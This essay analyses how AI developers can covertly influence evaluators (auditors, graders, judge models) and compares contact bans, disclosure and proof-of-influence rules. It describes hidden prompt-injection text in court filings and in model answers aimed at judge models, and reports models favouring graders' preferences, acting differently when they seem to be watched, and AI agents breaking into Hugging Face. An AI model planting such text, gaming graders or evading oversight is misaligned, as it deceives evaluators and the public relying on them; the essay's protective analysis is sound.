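# Protecting evaluators of AI systems from undisclosed influence by developers

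## Who evaluates AI systems, and how developers can influence them

An evaluation of an AI system is a test, or a series of tests, whose results others use to decide whether to release, buy or regulate the system. Researchers usually give the system questions or scenarios and analyse how it responds. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, some evaluations measure what a system can do, for example in hacking or biology, some look for problematic behaviour such as lying, and some assess the safety protocols of the developer, the company that built the system. The developer also runs many tests itself and often reports the results in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model. Because the developer benefits from good results, regulators, customers and the public also look for evaluations by outsiders.

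An evaluator is any person, organisation or AI model whose verdict on an AI system others rely on. Developers can often reach evaluators privately. A private communication is a message from a developer to an evaluator about an evaluation, with no record that the people who rely on the verdict, or an overseer acting for them, can see. Undisclosed influence is broader and includes any effect a developer has on a verdict that its readers do not learn about. A phone call, a consulting contract, a shortened test period or a sentence planted in a model's answer can all have such an effect.

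### One release and its evaluators

Evaluators come in three kinds: auditors, human graders and judge models. An auditor is an outside organisation that assesses a developer's systems or safety practices, often with access that the public lacks. A human grader scores a system's individual outputs, such as its answer to one question. A judge model is an AI model that does the same work as a human grader.

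Suppose a developer called Marlow plans to release a model, Marlow 5, in six weeks, and wants an outside auditor to judge whether it could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Marlow and the auditor first negotiate the fee, the dates, the questions the audit will cover and the version of the model the auditor will test, so Marlow has a say on every item. According to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026), until recently outside testers often saw only the final version, shortly before the public did. That leaves little time to act on a bad result. During testing, the auditor's staff need help from Marlow's engineers when an account stops working or the model refuses harmless questions, and in the same conversation the engineers can ask how the results look and comment on them. Marlow then checks the draft report for trade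 secrets and for details that would help an attacker, and can propose other changes at the same time. Contact continues after publication, since Marlow will want an auditor for Marlow 6 and the auditor would like the work.

The auditor also needs people to read the answers, so it hires a contractor, which recruits sixty biologists to score whether Marlow 5's laboratory instructions would work. Marlow can influence these graders without contacting them, through the scoring guide, if it supplied or edited one, or through the contractor, if the contractor also sells grading work to Marlow. A Marlow employee who knows one of the biologists could also text them directly. The answers may reveal, by name or by style, which company made the model, and a grader may have an opinion of that company or hope to work there. Blinding is the practice of withholding from graders information that should not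 affect their scores, such as who made the model.

Sixty biologists cannot read forty thousand answers, so the auditor gives most of the answers to a judge model. The judge receives the question, the answer and the scoring guide as text and returns a score. Marlow, the developer, cannot influence the judge through personal contact, but it trained the model that wrote every answer the judge reads, and an answer can contain words addressed to the judge. Marlow may also have trained its model on scores from the same judge or a similar one, and so fitted the model to that judge's biases. If the judge is itself a Marlow product, Marlow also controls its training and can switch to a different version partway through the test.

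The public eventually sees one line in a system card: outside experts found that Marlow 5 gives little help to an untrained person. That line may well be right, but a reader can't tell which of these contacts took place or whether any of them affected it.

### The position in late 2026

Outside evaluation quickly became more important in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) describes a wave of similar admissions that followed. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies to make a slowdown verifiable. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that the evaluators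 at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's are called embedded evaluators.

Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for this role. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. It added that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

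President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House accord on 29 September. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces its "four layers of controls and audits". Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended actions, and to empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works. It is also to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who makes the same check, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the rest. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The wording of the four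 layers calls for an independent auditor but does not set terms for who pays the auditor or how the auditor and the company may communicate.

On 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

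OpenAI had already made its own arrangements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Transluce and Goodfire. It named them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the actual terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who says none of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging tool its staff use. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has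 no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These evaluators are very small compared with the companies they assess. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Three outside researchers had six days on site for the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

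A developer may be rich enough to consider buying one of its own evaluators. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

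### Routes of influence

A developer can influence an evaluator's verdict by sending messages, offering money or jobs, or controlling access to the system or publication of the results. When the evaluator is an AI model, the developer can also influence the verdict through text the model reads or through its training.

Suppose Marlow's head of safety calls the lead auditor the night before the report is due and says that the word "substantial" is too strong. This is a merits communication, a message that bears on what the verdict should be. Messages about passwords or meeting rooms concern logistics and access. Pressure can also build up without any single statement that would look improper if published. Chiodo described to Krywko how embedded auditors get a desk, go to the Friday drinks and come to regard the staff almost as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle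 University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both are giving expert opinions, and neither cites a measured effect on audit results.

Money can influence an evaluator even when the developer asks for nothing. An auditor who hopes for the Marlow 6 contract, for example, may soften a sentence about Marlow 5. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and Accenture has a separate business relationship promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies. On the day the arrangement was announced, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Even METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

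Evaluators can also have career and family ties to developers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee left to work at METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. None of this shows that such ties changed any verdict. A rule against all such ties would leave few people able to do evaluations. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety in both nuclear power and AI, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the people they are assessing.

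Developers can limit what an evaluator finds by controlling access to the model. If a developer hands over its model late, the evaluator has time for fewer tests. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before its release. NPR reported that SecureBio received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

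Developers can limit assessors' access to people as well as their time. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which OpenAI staff they speak to. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. An employee with bad news to share will therefore know that the company is going to hear about the contact. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list.

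A developer that controls publication can let an auditor find everything and still keep the findings from the public. Marlow, for example, might mark the three worst of eleven findings as confidential. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, however, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may explain publicly how a redaction or a refused attestation limits its conclusions, so that readers know where evidence is missing and how far they can rely on the rest.

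An answer can contain text that influences the judge model scoring it. For example, Marlow 5 might end an answer on fermentation with the claim that expert reviewers have already found the answer harmless, and the judge might then score it as harmless. Marlow 5 could produce that claim without anyone at Marlow having written it. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, and the model can learn whatever behaviour earns high scores. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models can increasingly favour graders' preferences over users' instructions as this training proceeds.

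The model under test may also behave differently depending on who appears to be evaluating it. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied what they were told about the user's identity. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. A contact log, a dated record of every communication between developer and evaluator about an evaluation, would not show this effect.

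### Legitimate contact and steering

An auditor who never spoke to Marlow would do a poor job. Auditors need accounts, documents and a working copy of the model. They also need advice on getting the model to perform at its best, because a low score may reflect clumsy prompting rather than the model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum explains in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), its account of practice among leading developers, that results can change with minor edits to a prompt or with settings such as temperature, which governs how random a model's output is. An outside team that wants to repeat a developer's test therefore needs a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and the scoring guide. The forum also favours repeated exchanges between reviewers and developers when reviewers assess a whole safety argument.

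Developers have their own reasons to like close contact with evaluators, but their critics want contact too. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and Chiodo's main complaint about document access is that auditors primarily need access to people.

Steering is contact that pushes the verdict towards the result the developer wants, whatever the evidence supports. The same message, such as a bug report, can both help the evaluator and steer the verdict. Suppose an auditor gives Marlow 5 a hundred tasks and will classify it as dangerous if it passes at least half. It passes 52. The developer, Marlow, then points out that six of the tasks it passed were faulty because the question contained the answer. The auditor checks, agrees and removes them, which leaves 46 passes out of 94, or 49%, so the model is no longer classified as dangerous.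 Marlow's report was accurate, but Marlow also knew of eight tasks that the model had failed only because a software tool was broken, and did not report them. Removing those as well would bring the score to 46 out of 86, or 53%, and the model would again be classified as dangerous.

On a coding test that helps to sell the product, Marlow would do the reverse, reporting the broken tool within the hour and saying nothing about the leaked answers. An evaluator who hears from a developer only when the developer stands to gain gets a biased selection of true facts. Nobody could detect the bias by reading the message, because it comes from what the developer knew and left out.

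Sorting messages by subject does not separate acceptable communication from improper influence. Marlow's bug report was a merits communication, and the auditor was right to act on it. A notice that the test period will be a day shorter is purely logistical, but it may change the verdict more than any argument would. Sorting by intention is hardly better, because an engineer who sincerely thinks a test is unfair writes much the same email as one who has orders to lower the score.

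Rules against undisclosed influence deal with this in different ways. A contact ban prohibits certain communications, whether or not they change the verdict. A disclosure rule allows a communication or a tie if it is recorded, for instance in a contact log. Under a proof-of-influence rule, a developer is in breach only if someone shows that the contact changed the verdict. In Marlow's case, that person would first have to find out about the eight broken tasks.

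## Choosing between a ban, a disclosure rule and proof of influence

Suppose Marlow's head of safety makes the phone call about the word "substantial", and the published report has "moderate" instead. A state health agency that relied on the report learns of the call and complains. The rule that applied to the audit determines what the agency has to show.

Under a contact ban, the agency must show that the call took place and that it concerned the verdict. Under a disclosure rule, it must show that the call took place and that nobody recorded it. Under a proof-of-influence rule, it must also show that the auditor would have kept the word "substantial" without the call. That is much harder than proving the call itself, which phone records can do, because the auditor may already have had doubts about the word and may honestly not know why they changed it.

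A wide contact ban covers every merits communication, even a comment that Marlow sends openly, while a narrow ban covers only those outside an agreed channel, such as a shared mailbox that an overseer can read. A narrow ban is close to a disclosure rule and differs mainly in timing. It lets an overseer follow the exchange as it happens, whereas a disclosure rule lets the two sides talk alone and file a summary afterwards, which can leave out a hint or a tone of voice.

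US law has versions of all these rules, which protect agency officials, company auditors and jurors.

### Officials who decide a case

Some US federal agencies decide disputes after a hearing that resembles a trial. Section 557(d) of title 5 of the US Code, printed in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act*, forbids any interested person outside the agency to make a private, one-sided ("ex parte") communication "relevant to the merits" to an official involved in the decision. Officials may not start such a conversation either. An official who receives a prohibited message must put it and any reply on the public record, with a written summary of anything oral. If a party knowingly broke the rule, the presiding official can require it to explain why it should not lose its claim. The ban starts at the latest when the agency announces the hearing, and earlier for anyone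 who already knows that a hearing is coming.

A complainant under section 557(d) does not need to show that a private message changed the decision. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia enforced the section strictly in 2004, in *Electric Power Supply Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (reproduced by FindLaw). The commission, which regulates wholesale electricity markets, wanted to exempt its conversations with "market monitors", private parties who watch those markets and report on them. It proposed to record a monitor's private message only if it had relied on the message in its decision. This was close to a proof-of-influence rule in which the officials who received the message would decide whether it had influenced them.

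The court struck the exemption down. It held that officials must disclose every private message relevant to the merits, whether or not they relied on it. It also rejected the commission's argument that the power companies' trade association could not sue without showing harm to its members' finances. It reasoned that the law protects a party's right to fair decision-making, which includes knowing the arguments put to the official and having a chance to answer them. Disclosure also prevents the appearance of impropriety.

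The opinion also covers messages that appear to be about logistics. Section 557(d) allows requests for status reports, but the congressional committee behind the law warned that such a request can be an "indirect or subtle effort" to influence the outcome. Officials must therefore consider whether a message could affect the decision, whatever it is called, and should treat it as ex parte when in doubt. An auditor could apply the same standard to Marlow's notice that the test period will be a day shorter.

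A breach of the ban does not automatically cancel the decision. The leading case is Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization v. Federal Labor Relations Authority (PATCO), which the same court decided in 1982. The authority had stripped the controllers' union of its right to represent them after an illegal strike. While the case was pending, the president of another union discussed it over dinner with one of the authority's members. The court found serious fault with that conversation but let the decision stand. To decide whether improper contact had "irrevocably tainted" the process, the court considered how grave the contact was, whether it may have influenced the result, whether the party behind it benefited, whether opponents had a chance to answer, and whether sending the case back would serve any purpose.

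Evaluators could likewise treat the breach and the validity of the verdict as separate questions. If the lead auditor's dated notes show that she chose "moderate" two days before Marlow called, the report can stand and Marlow can still face a penalty for the call.

### Bans and disclosure side by side

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, applies different contact rules to different kinds of decision. *The Federal Communications Commission Revised Ex Parte Rules*, a 1997 fact sheet republished by FindLaw, explains the system, though deadlines and other details may have changed since.

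The FCC treats applications for radio licences as "restricted" proceedings. Anyone who writes to the decision-makers about the merits must send copies to all parties, and nobody may speak to them about the merits unless all parties had notice and a chance to attend. Most rulemaking is "permit-but-disclose". A company may meet officials alone, but if it presents new data or arguments it must file a summary by the next business day. A list of topics or a description of one or two sentences is not enough. In "exempt" proceedings, such as early inquiries before the FCC has proposed anything, contact is unrestricted.

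The FCC's definition of a merits presentation is useful for evaluators because it covers disguised pressure. A question about the status of a case is normally harmless, but it becomes a presentation if the person asking favours a result, explains why the timing matters to them or suggests a date for the decision. Under this definition, "When will the report be ready?" would be a status question, but "Will it be ready before our launch on the 14th?" would be a presentation.

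The FCC also has a quiet period. Once it announces that it will take up a matter at a meeting, almost all presentations to decision-makers must stop, even those that every party can see, until it releases its decision or takes the matter off the agenda. An auditor could adopt a similar period between the final draft and publication, when a developer knows which statements it objects to.

One FCC exception would be dangerous to copy. It lets the only party to a restricted proceeding talk to officials freely, because nobody else has a right to notice. Marlow is the only party to its own audit, so the same exception would exempt everything it tells the auditor. People with opposing interests, such as those a dangerous model might harm, do not take part, so the argument from fairness to an opponent is weaker in AI evaluation. But an audit also has no opponent to notice a misleading argument,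 so somebody else has to be able to read what Marlow told the auditor.

The history of US rulemaking is a warning against overly broad bans. In informal rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments and then decides. In Home Box Office v. FCC (1977), the appeals court for the District of Columbia nearly banned private contact during this process. According to *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (Nathanson, 1977), the ruling meant that once an agency had published its proposal, officials could discuss the merits with interested people only in public meetings, and all written messages on the merits had to go into the public file.

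The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, opposed a general ban of this kind. It argued that a ban would make rulemaking slow, complicated and expensive, and might keep relevant information from the agency. It recommended instead that agencies promptly publish written messages on the merits. The appeals court that issued the Home Box Office ruling narrowed it within months and again in 1981.

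ACUS's current advice, *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking* (2025), recommends no restrictions on private contact before an agency publishes its proposal, and disclosure of such contact while comments are open. Once comments close, it recommends disclosing private contact that contains significant new information, if the agency considered or relied on it. ACUS acknowledges that private contact can give powerful interests undue influence, but it also values agencies' continuing contact with the industries they regulate.

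Reaching a verdict on Marlow 5 is like deciding a case, because it concerns one named company and depends on evidence about its product. Writing a general test that ten developers will later face is more like rulemaking. Marlow's engineers may know better than anyone how many laboratory tasks a biology test needs, and they can give that advice before anybody knows how Marlow 5 will score. Disclosure is a reasonable rule for advice given at that stage. Once testing starts, the same advice could decide whether Marlow 5 passes.

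### Company auditors and jurors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 13b2-2 bars a company's officers and directors, and people acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the accountant who audits the company's financial statements. The SEC has to show that the person knew or should have known that the action, "if successful", could make the statements materially misleading. It does not have to show that the auditor gave in, so an executive who threatens to drop the auditor over an honest objection can break the rule even if the auditor ignores the threat.

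Unlike a contact ban, Rule 13b2-2 lets a finance director dispute the value of a warehouse with an auditor, as long as the argument is honest. But it also covers misleading statements that a contact ban would allow. Marlow's selective bug report, which left out the eight tasks with the broken tool, could have gone through an approved channel, so a contact ban would not have caught it. A rule against misleading the evaluator might have, though somebody would still have to prove that Marlow knew, or should have known, about the eight tasks. Rule 13b2-2 covers only audits and reviews of financial statements, so AI evaluators would need an equivalent in a contract or a new law.

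US courts have shifted the burden of proof in cases of private contact with jurors. In Remmer v. United States (1954), someone suggested to a juror in a tax-evasion trial that he could profit from a verdict for the defendant. The juror told the judge, and the FBI investigated during the trial, but the defence found out only after the conviction. The Supreme Court held that private contact with a juror about a pending criminal case is presumed prejudicial, and that the government bears a heavy burden of showing it was harmless. Lower courts have since disagreed about how much of this presumption survives.

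A presumption of this kind falls between a ban and a rule requiring proof of influence. The health agency would show that Marlow called, and Marlow would have to show that the call made no difference, for example by producing earlier drafts. The developer and the auditor hold the drafts, notes and call records, so the burden falls on people who can meet it. The presumption also gives them a reason to keep those records.

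### Hidden instructions in a Connecticut court

A Connecticut court applied these ideas to text addressed to an AI reader. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing New York Bariatric Group, a medical company, over access to health records. He had asked unsuccessfully for a default, a ruling against an opponent who fails to respond in time, and he filed a new motion on 24 July 2026. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper.

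The white space contained instructions in tiny white text for any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing and help reverse the clerk's earlier refusal. Another filing from the same day contained a shorter version. Such hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection, an attempt to control an AI model by planting commands in material it processes. Job applicants and academics have tried the same trick on AI systems that screen résumés and manuscripts, according to *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026).

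On 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more text, including a greeting and a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip. At the hearing on 4 August he described the original instructions as an "audit" of the court's AI systems and the later messages as a joke. Spader was not persuaded, and he issued his decision two days later.

Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings and that Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy. The hidden text therefore had no effect on the ruling, but Spader sanctioned Elliott anyway. Central to his reasoning was the sentence "The wrong lies in the attempt", quoted in Berman (2026), *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. Spader compared the hidden text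 to ex parte contact because it was meant to affect the decision through a channel the other side could not see or answer. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that he also compared it to sending an automated agent to communicate covertly with a juror during a trial.

Spader had no specific rule to apply. Connecticut had adopted rules in June on AI in court filings, but they covered invented citations and other errors in AI output. Ward explains that Spader relied instead on the older duties of good faith and candour and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. Spader had no general objection to AI and had used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian decision on the same subject. He wrote that Elliott was free to address the court's possible use of AI in plain, visible words.

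In that Brazilian decision, from May 2026, a labour court fined two lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about $16,000, and referred them to the bar. They had hidden an instruction telling the court's AI to treat their filing lightly and leave the attached documents unchallenged. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) reports that the court's system, Galileu, flagged the passage before its AI model processed the document. This attempt failed too, so a proof-of-influence rule would have applied to neither case.

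Elliott gave 404 Media a defence that an AI developer might also use. He argued that either no AI read the instruction, and nobody would ever discover it, or an AI did read it, and the audit succeeded by revealing that the court used one. He leaves out the possibility that an AI reads the instruction and follows it, in which case the defendant would lose ground without knowing why. He was also wrong that nobody but an AI would discover the instruction, since a human reader found it. 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against it. When asked, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This was one informal trial, and other models might respond differently.

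The sanction was mild, since Elliott may continue his case but must file everything on paper at the clerk's office. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* calls this fairly generous for someone who carried on after being caught. Elliott objected that hidden text could survive on paper if the clerk later scanned it. The case is relevant to a contact ban because Spader punished an attempt without proof of harm and still kept the penalty proportionate.

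The decision is a limited precedent for AI evaluation. It comes from one state trial judge, who found no earlier US decision on the same conduct. He could use the powers courts have over people who file documents, which an auditor lacks unless a contract or statute grants them. He also stressed that Elliott planted the text deliberately, whereas Marlow 5 might produce text aimed at a judge model without anyone at Marlow having planned it. The auditor can screen answers for such text and remove it whoever was responsible, but the contract should specify when Marlow also owes a penalty.

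### How large the penalty has to be

The practical case for a ban rests on a calculation. Suppose Marlow gains an amount G if it secretly influences a verdict. Suppose also, for illustration, that someone discovers the contact with probability 0.3 and, having discovered it, can prove with probability 0.1 that it changed the verdict.

Under a proof-of-influence rule, the probability that Marlow pays the penalty P is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The rule deters Marlow only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

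0.03 × P > G, so P must exceed about 33G.

Under a contact ban, discovery is enough:

0.3 × P > G, so P must exceed about 3.3G.

If the favourable verdict is worth $10 million to Marlow, the penalty has to be above $333 million under the proof-of-influence rule and above $33 million under the ban. The ratio between these penalties depends only on how hard influence is to prove. If the probability of proof is 0.1, the ban requires a tenth of the penalty. A presumption like the one in Remmer requires a penalty close to the ban's. If Marlow can show that the contact was harmless in one case out of ten, it pays with probability 0.27, and the penalty must exceed $37 million.

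The calculation assumes that the call works. If it works only half the time, Marlow's expected gain falls to 0.5G, and a ban needs a penalty of only about 1.7G. Under the proof-of-influence rule, the penalty needed stays at 33G. Nobody can prove an effect when the call fails, so Marlow's risk of punishment falls by half along with its gain. The rule therefore gives a developer no reason to avoid attempts that are unlikely to work.

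Penalties are also limited in practice. An auditor in a voluntary scheme may be able to withdraw its report, publicise the breach and keep a deposit, which together might amount to a penalty of 5G. That would be enough under the ban but not under the proof-of-influence rule.

None of this helps with the 70% of contact in the example that nobody discovers. If Marlow's staff switch from company email to personal phones and the probability of discovery falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the ban needs a penalty of 33G, as the proof-of-influence rule did before. If better records raise the probability to 0.6, a penalty just above 1.7G is enough. Contact logs and supervised conversations therefore matter as much as the ban itself.

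A disclosure rule has the same effect on secret contact as a ban, provided the penalty for failing to record a message is as large as the ban's. The choice between them therefore depends on what happens when a developer tries to influence an evaluator openly.

The model also treats Marlow as a single decision-maker that weighs its gains against its risks. In a real company, the executive who decides may earn a bonus from the launch while the shareholders pay the fine. Under any of these rules, penalties on the company will deter that executive less than the calculation suggests.

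### Objections to contact bans

ACUS's worry about losing information applies to AI evaluation too. A wide ban would have blocked Marlow's accurate report of the six faulty tasks, whereas a narrow ban would have let Marlow send it through the agreed channel. But an engineer who would say on the phone that a task "looks a bit off" may wait for a lawyer to approve the same remark before writing it in that channel. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, so a day of legal review would have used a quarter of its testing time. Evaluators also cannot put these messages in a public file like the FCC's, because messages about a pathogen test may contain dangerous details. An overseer would have to read them confidentially.

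Bans also cover harmless contact. Most conversations between an engineer and an auditor are presumably innocent, but someone who forgets to log one still breaks the rule. The FCC exempts casual or inadvertent remarks and routine procedural questions, while the committee behind section 557(d) preferred to err on the strict side. The strict approach suits evaluators better as long as compliance is easy. Copying a message into a log takes a few seconds, and the penalty for a first harmless omission can be a late entry and a note in the report. If every entry needed a lawyer's approval, people would avoid useful conversations.

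A harder problem is that developers can influence auditors in other ways. A ban on calls does not affect the Marlow 6 contract. Suppose a hint about future work would bring Marlow 80% of G, the gain from a call, with almost no risk of a penalty. Marlow would respond to the ban by switching to hints, which leave fewer traces, and the public would be little better off. It is an open question how many developers would do this, and a hint is less precise than a call because it cannot direct the auditor to one word in one paragraph. Even so, a contact ban needs to come with rules on money, jobs and access.

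A badly drafted ban could also silence the developer's staff. An employee who thinks Marlow has hidden a dangerous result must be able to tell the auditor without telling Marlow. The FCC exempts presentations where confidentiality protects the speaker from reprisals, and an evaluation contract needs the same exemption. The auditor can give the overseer a record of the conversation in a file that Marlow cannot open.

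These objections weigh heavily against a wide ban during testing but much less against a narrow one, because a narrow ban still lets a developer with a good argument make it where an overseer can read it.

### When disclosure makes matters worse

Disclosure is attractive because it lets people keep sharing information and leaves readers to judge its value. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether people can make that judgment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked estimators to value jars of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine each jar closely and then suggest a value. The researchers paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator's answer was and others according to how high it was, which gave the second group a reason to exaggerate. They told only some estimators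 how their adviser was paid.

Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed gave more inflated advice than those whose conflict stayed hidden. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their answers were less accurate than those of estimators who didn't know about the conflict, and the advisers earned more. The researchers suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected their advice to be discounted, while others may have felt that the warning freed them from the duty to be impartial.

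In an AI evaluation, the evaluator is in the adviser's position and the reader of the report is in the estimator's. Readers who see a disclosure such as "Marlow paid for this audit" learn that the audit may be biased but not by how much, so they may discount its findings too little. The auditor may also feel freer to be generous to Marlow once the payment is disclosed.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI evaluation. The participants had no professional reputation to protect, and the advisers faced no penalty for exaggerating. An auditor whose errors may come to light later has more reason to be careful. The experiment also concerned disclosing a payment rather than disclosing what someone said. If a log contains Marlow's whole argument about the word "substantial", a specialist can check the argument instead of guessing how much to discount it. Disclosure is therefore a better rule for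 arguments and corrections than for financial ties, and it works best when the record includes the content of the message and someone competent reads it.

The table below applies this reasoning to an evaluator's likely contacts with a developer, assuming that the evaluation contract gives an overseer access to the log.

| Communication | Rule | What a complainant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a general test standard, before testing of any particular model | Disclosure, with the content of the advice | The developer gave advice and the evaluator did not publish it |
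| Passwords, meeting times and broken accounts | Free contact, with a routine log entry | The message also argued for a result or pressed for a date |
| A shorter test period or a different model version | Disclosure in the final report | The change took place and the report omits it |
| A bug report or factual correction during testing | Narrow ban: agreed channel only, with a duty to report known faults in both directions | The developer went outside the channel, or withheld a fault it knew of |
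| An argument about the wording or the verdict, before the final draft | Narrow ban: agreed channel only | The developer made the argument privately |
| Any comment on the verdict between the final draft and publication | Wide ban, except for security emergencies | The developer sent the comment |
| A threat, a job offer or a deliberately misleading statement | Wide ban, which disclosure does not cure | The developer knew or should have known that the act could distort the verdict if it succeeded |
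| Text in an answer that tells a grader or judge model how to score it | Wide ban on planting it; the evaluator removes it whatever its origin | For removal, the text is there; for a penalty, someone planted it or broke a duty to check for it |
| An employee's warning about the developer | Exempt from the ban, with a confidential record | Nothing, because the contact is lawful |

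## Appointing and paying evaluators

Marlow could obey every rule on contact and still get a lenient report by hiring a lenient auditor. Suppose five qualified, honest auditors could test Marlow 5, but some work harder than others to get the best performance out of a model. The model's true pass rate is 54%, and the auditors' typical results follow a bell curve around that rate with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An auditor chosen at random would report 54% on average. If Marlow studies the auditors' earlier reports and hires the most lenient, it can expect about 48%, because the lowest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The auditor classifies the model as dangerous at 50% or above, so Marlow's choice moves the average result from above the threshold to below it.

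The hope of repeat work adds to the pressure. Suppose each audit earns the auditor a profit of $200,000, and Marlow rehires an auditor it likes four times out of five. Such an auditor can expect four more audits on average (0.8 / 0.2), worth $800,000. If a harsh report would end the relationship, an auditor that honestly writes one loses $800,000 in expected profit, even if Marlow never mentions future work.

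### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires heavily polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

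Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so no factory could reward or punish its auditor. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter such as soot). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which would be unlikely in real emissions. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited factories under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a difference in skill or character between the two sets of auditors cannot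 explain the result.

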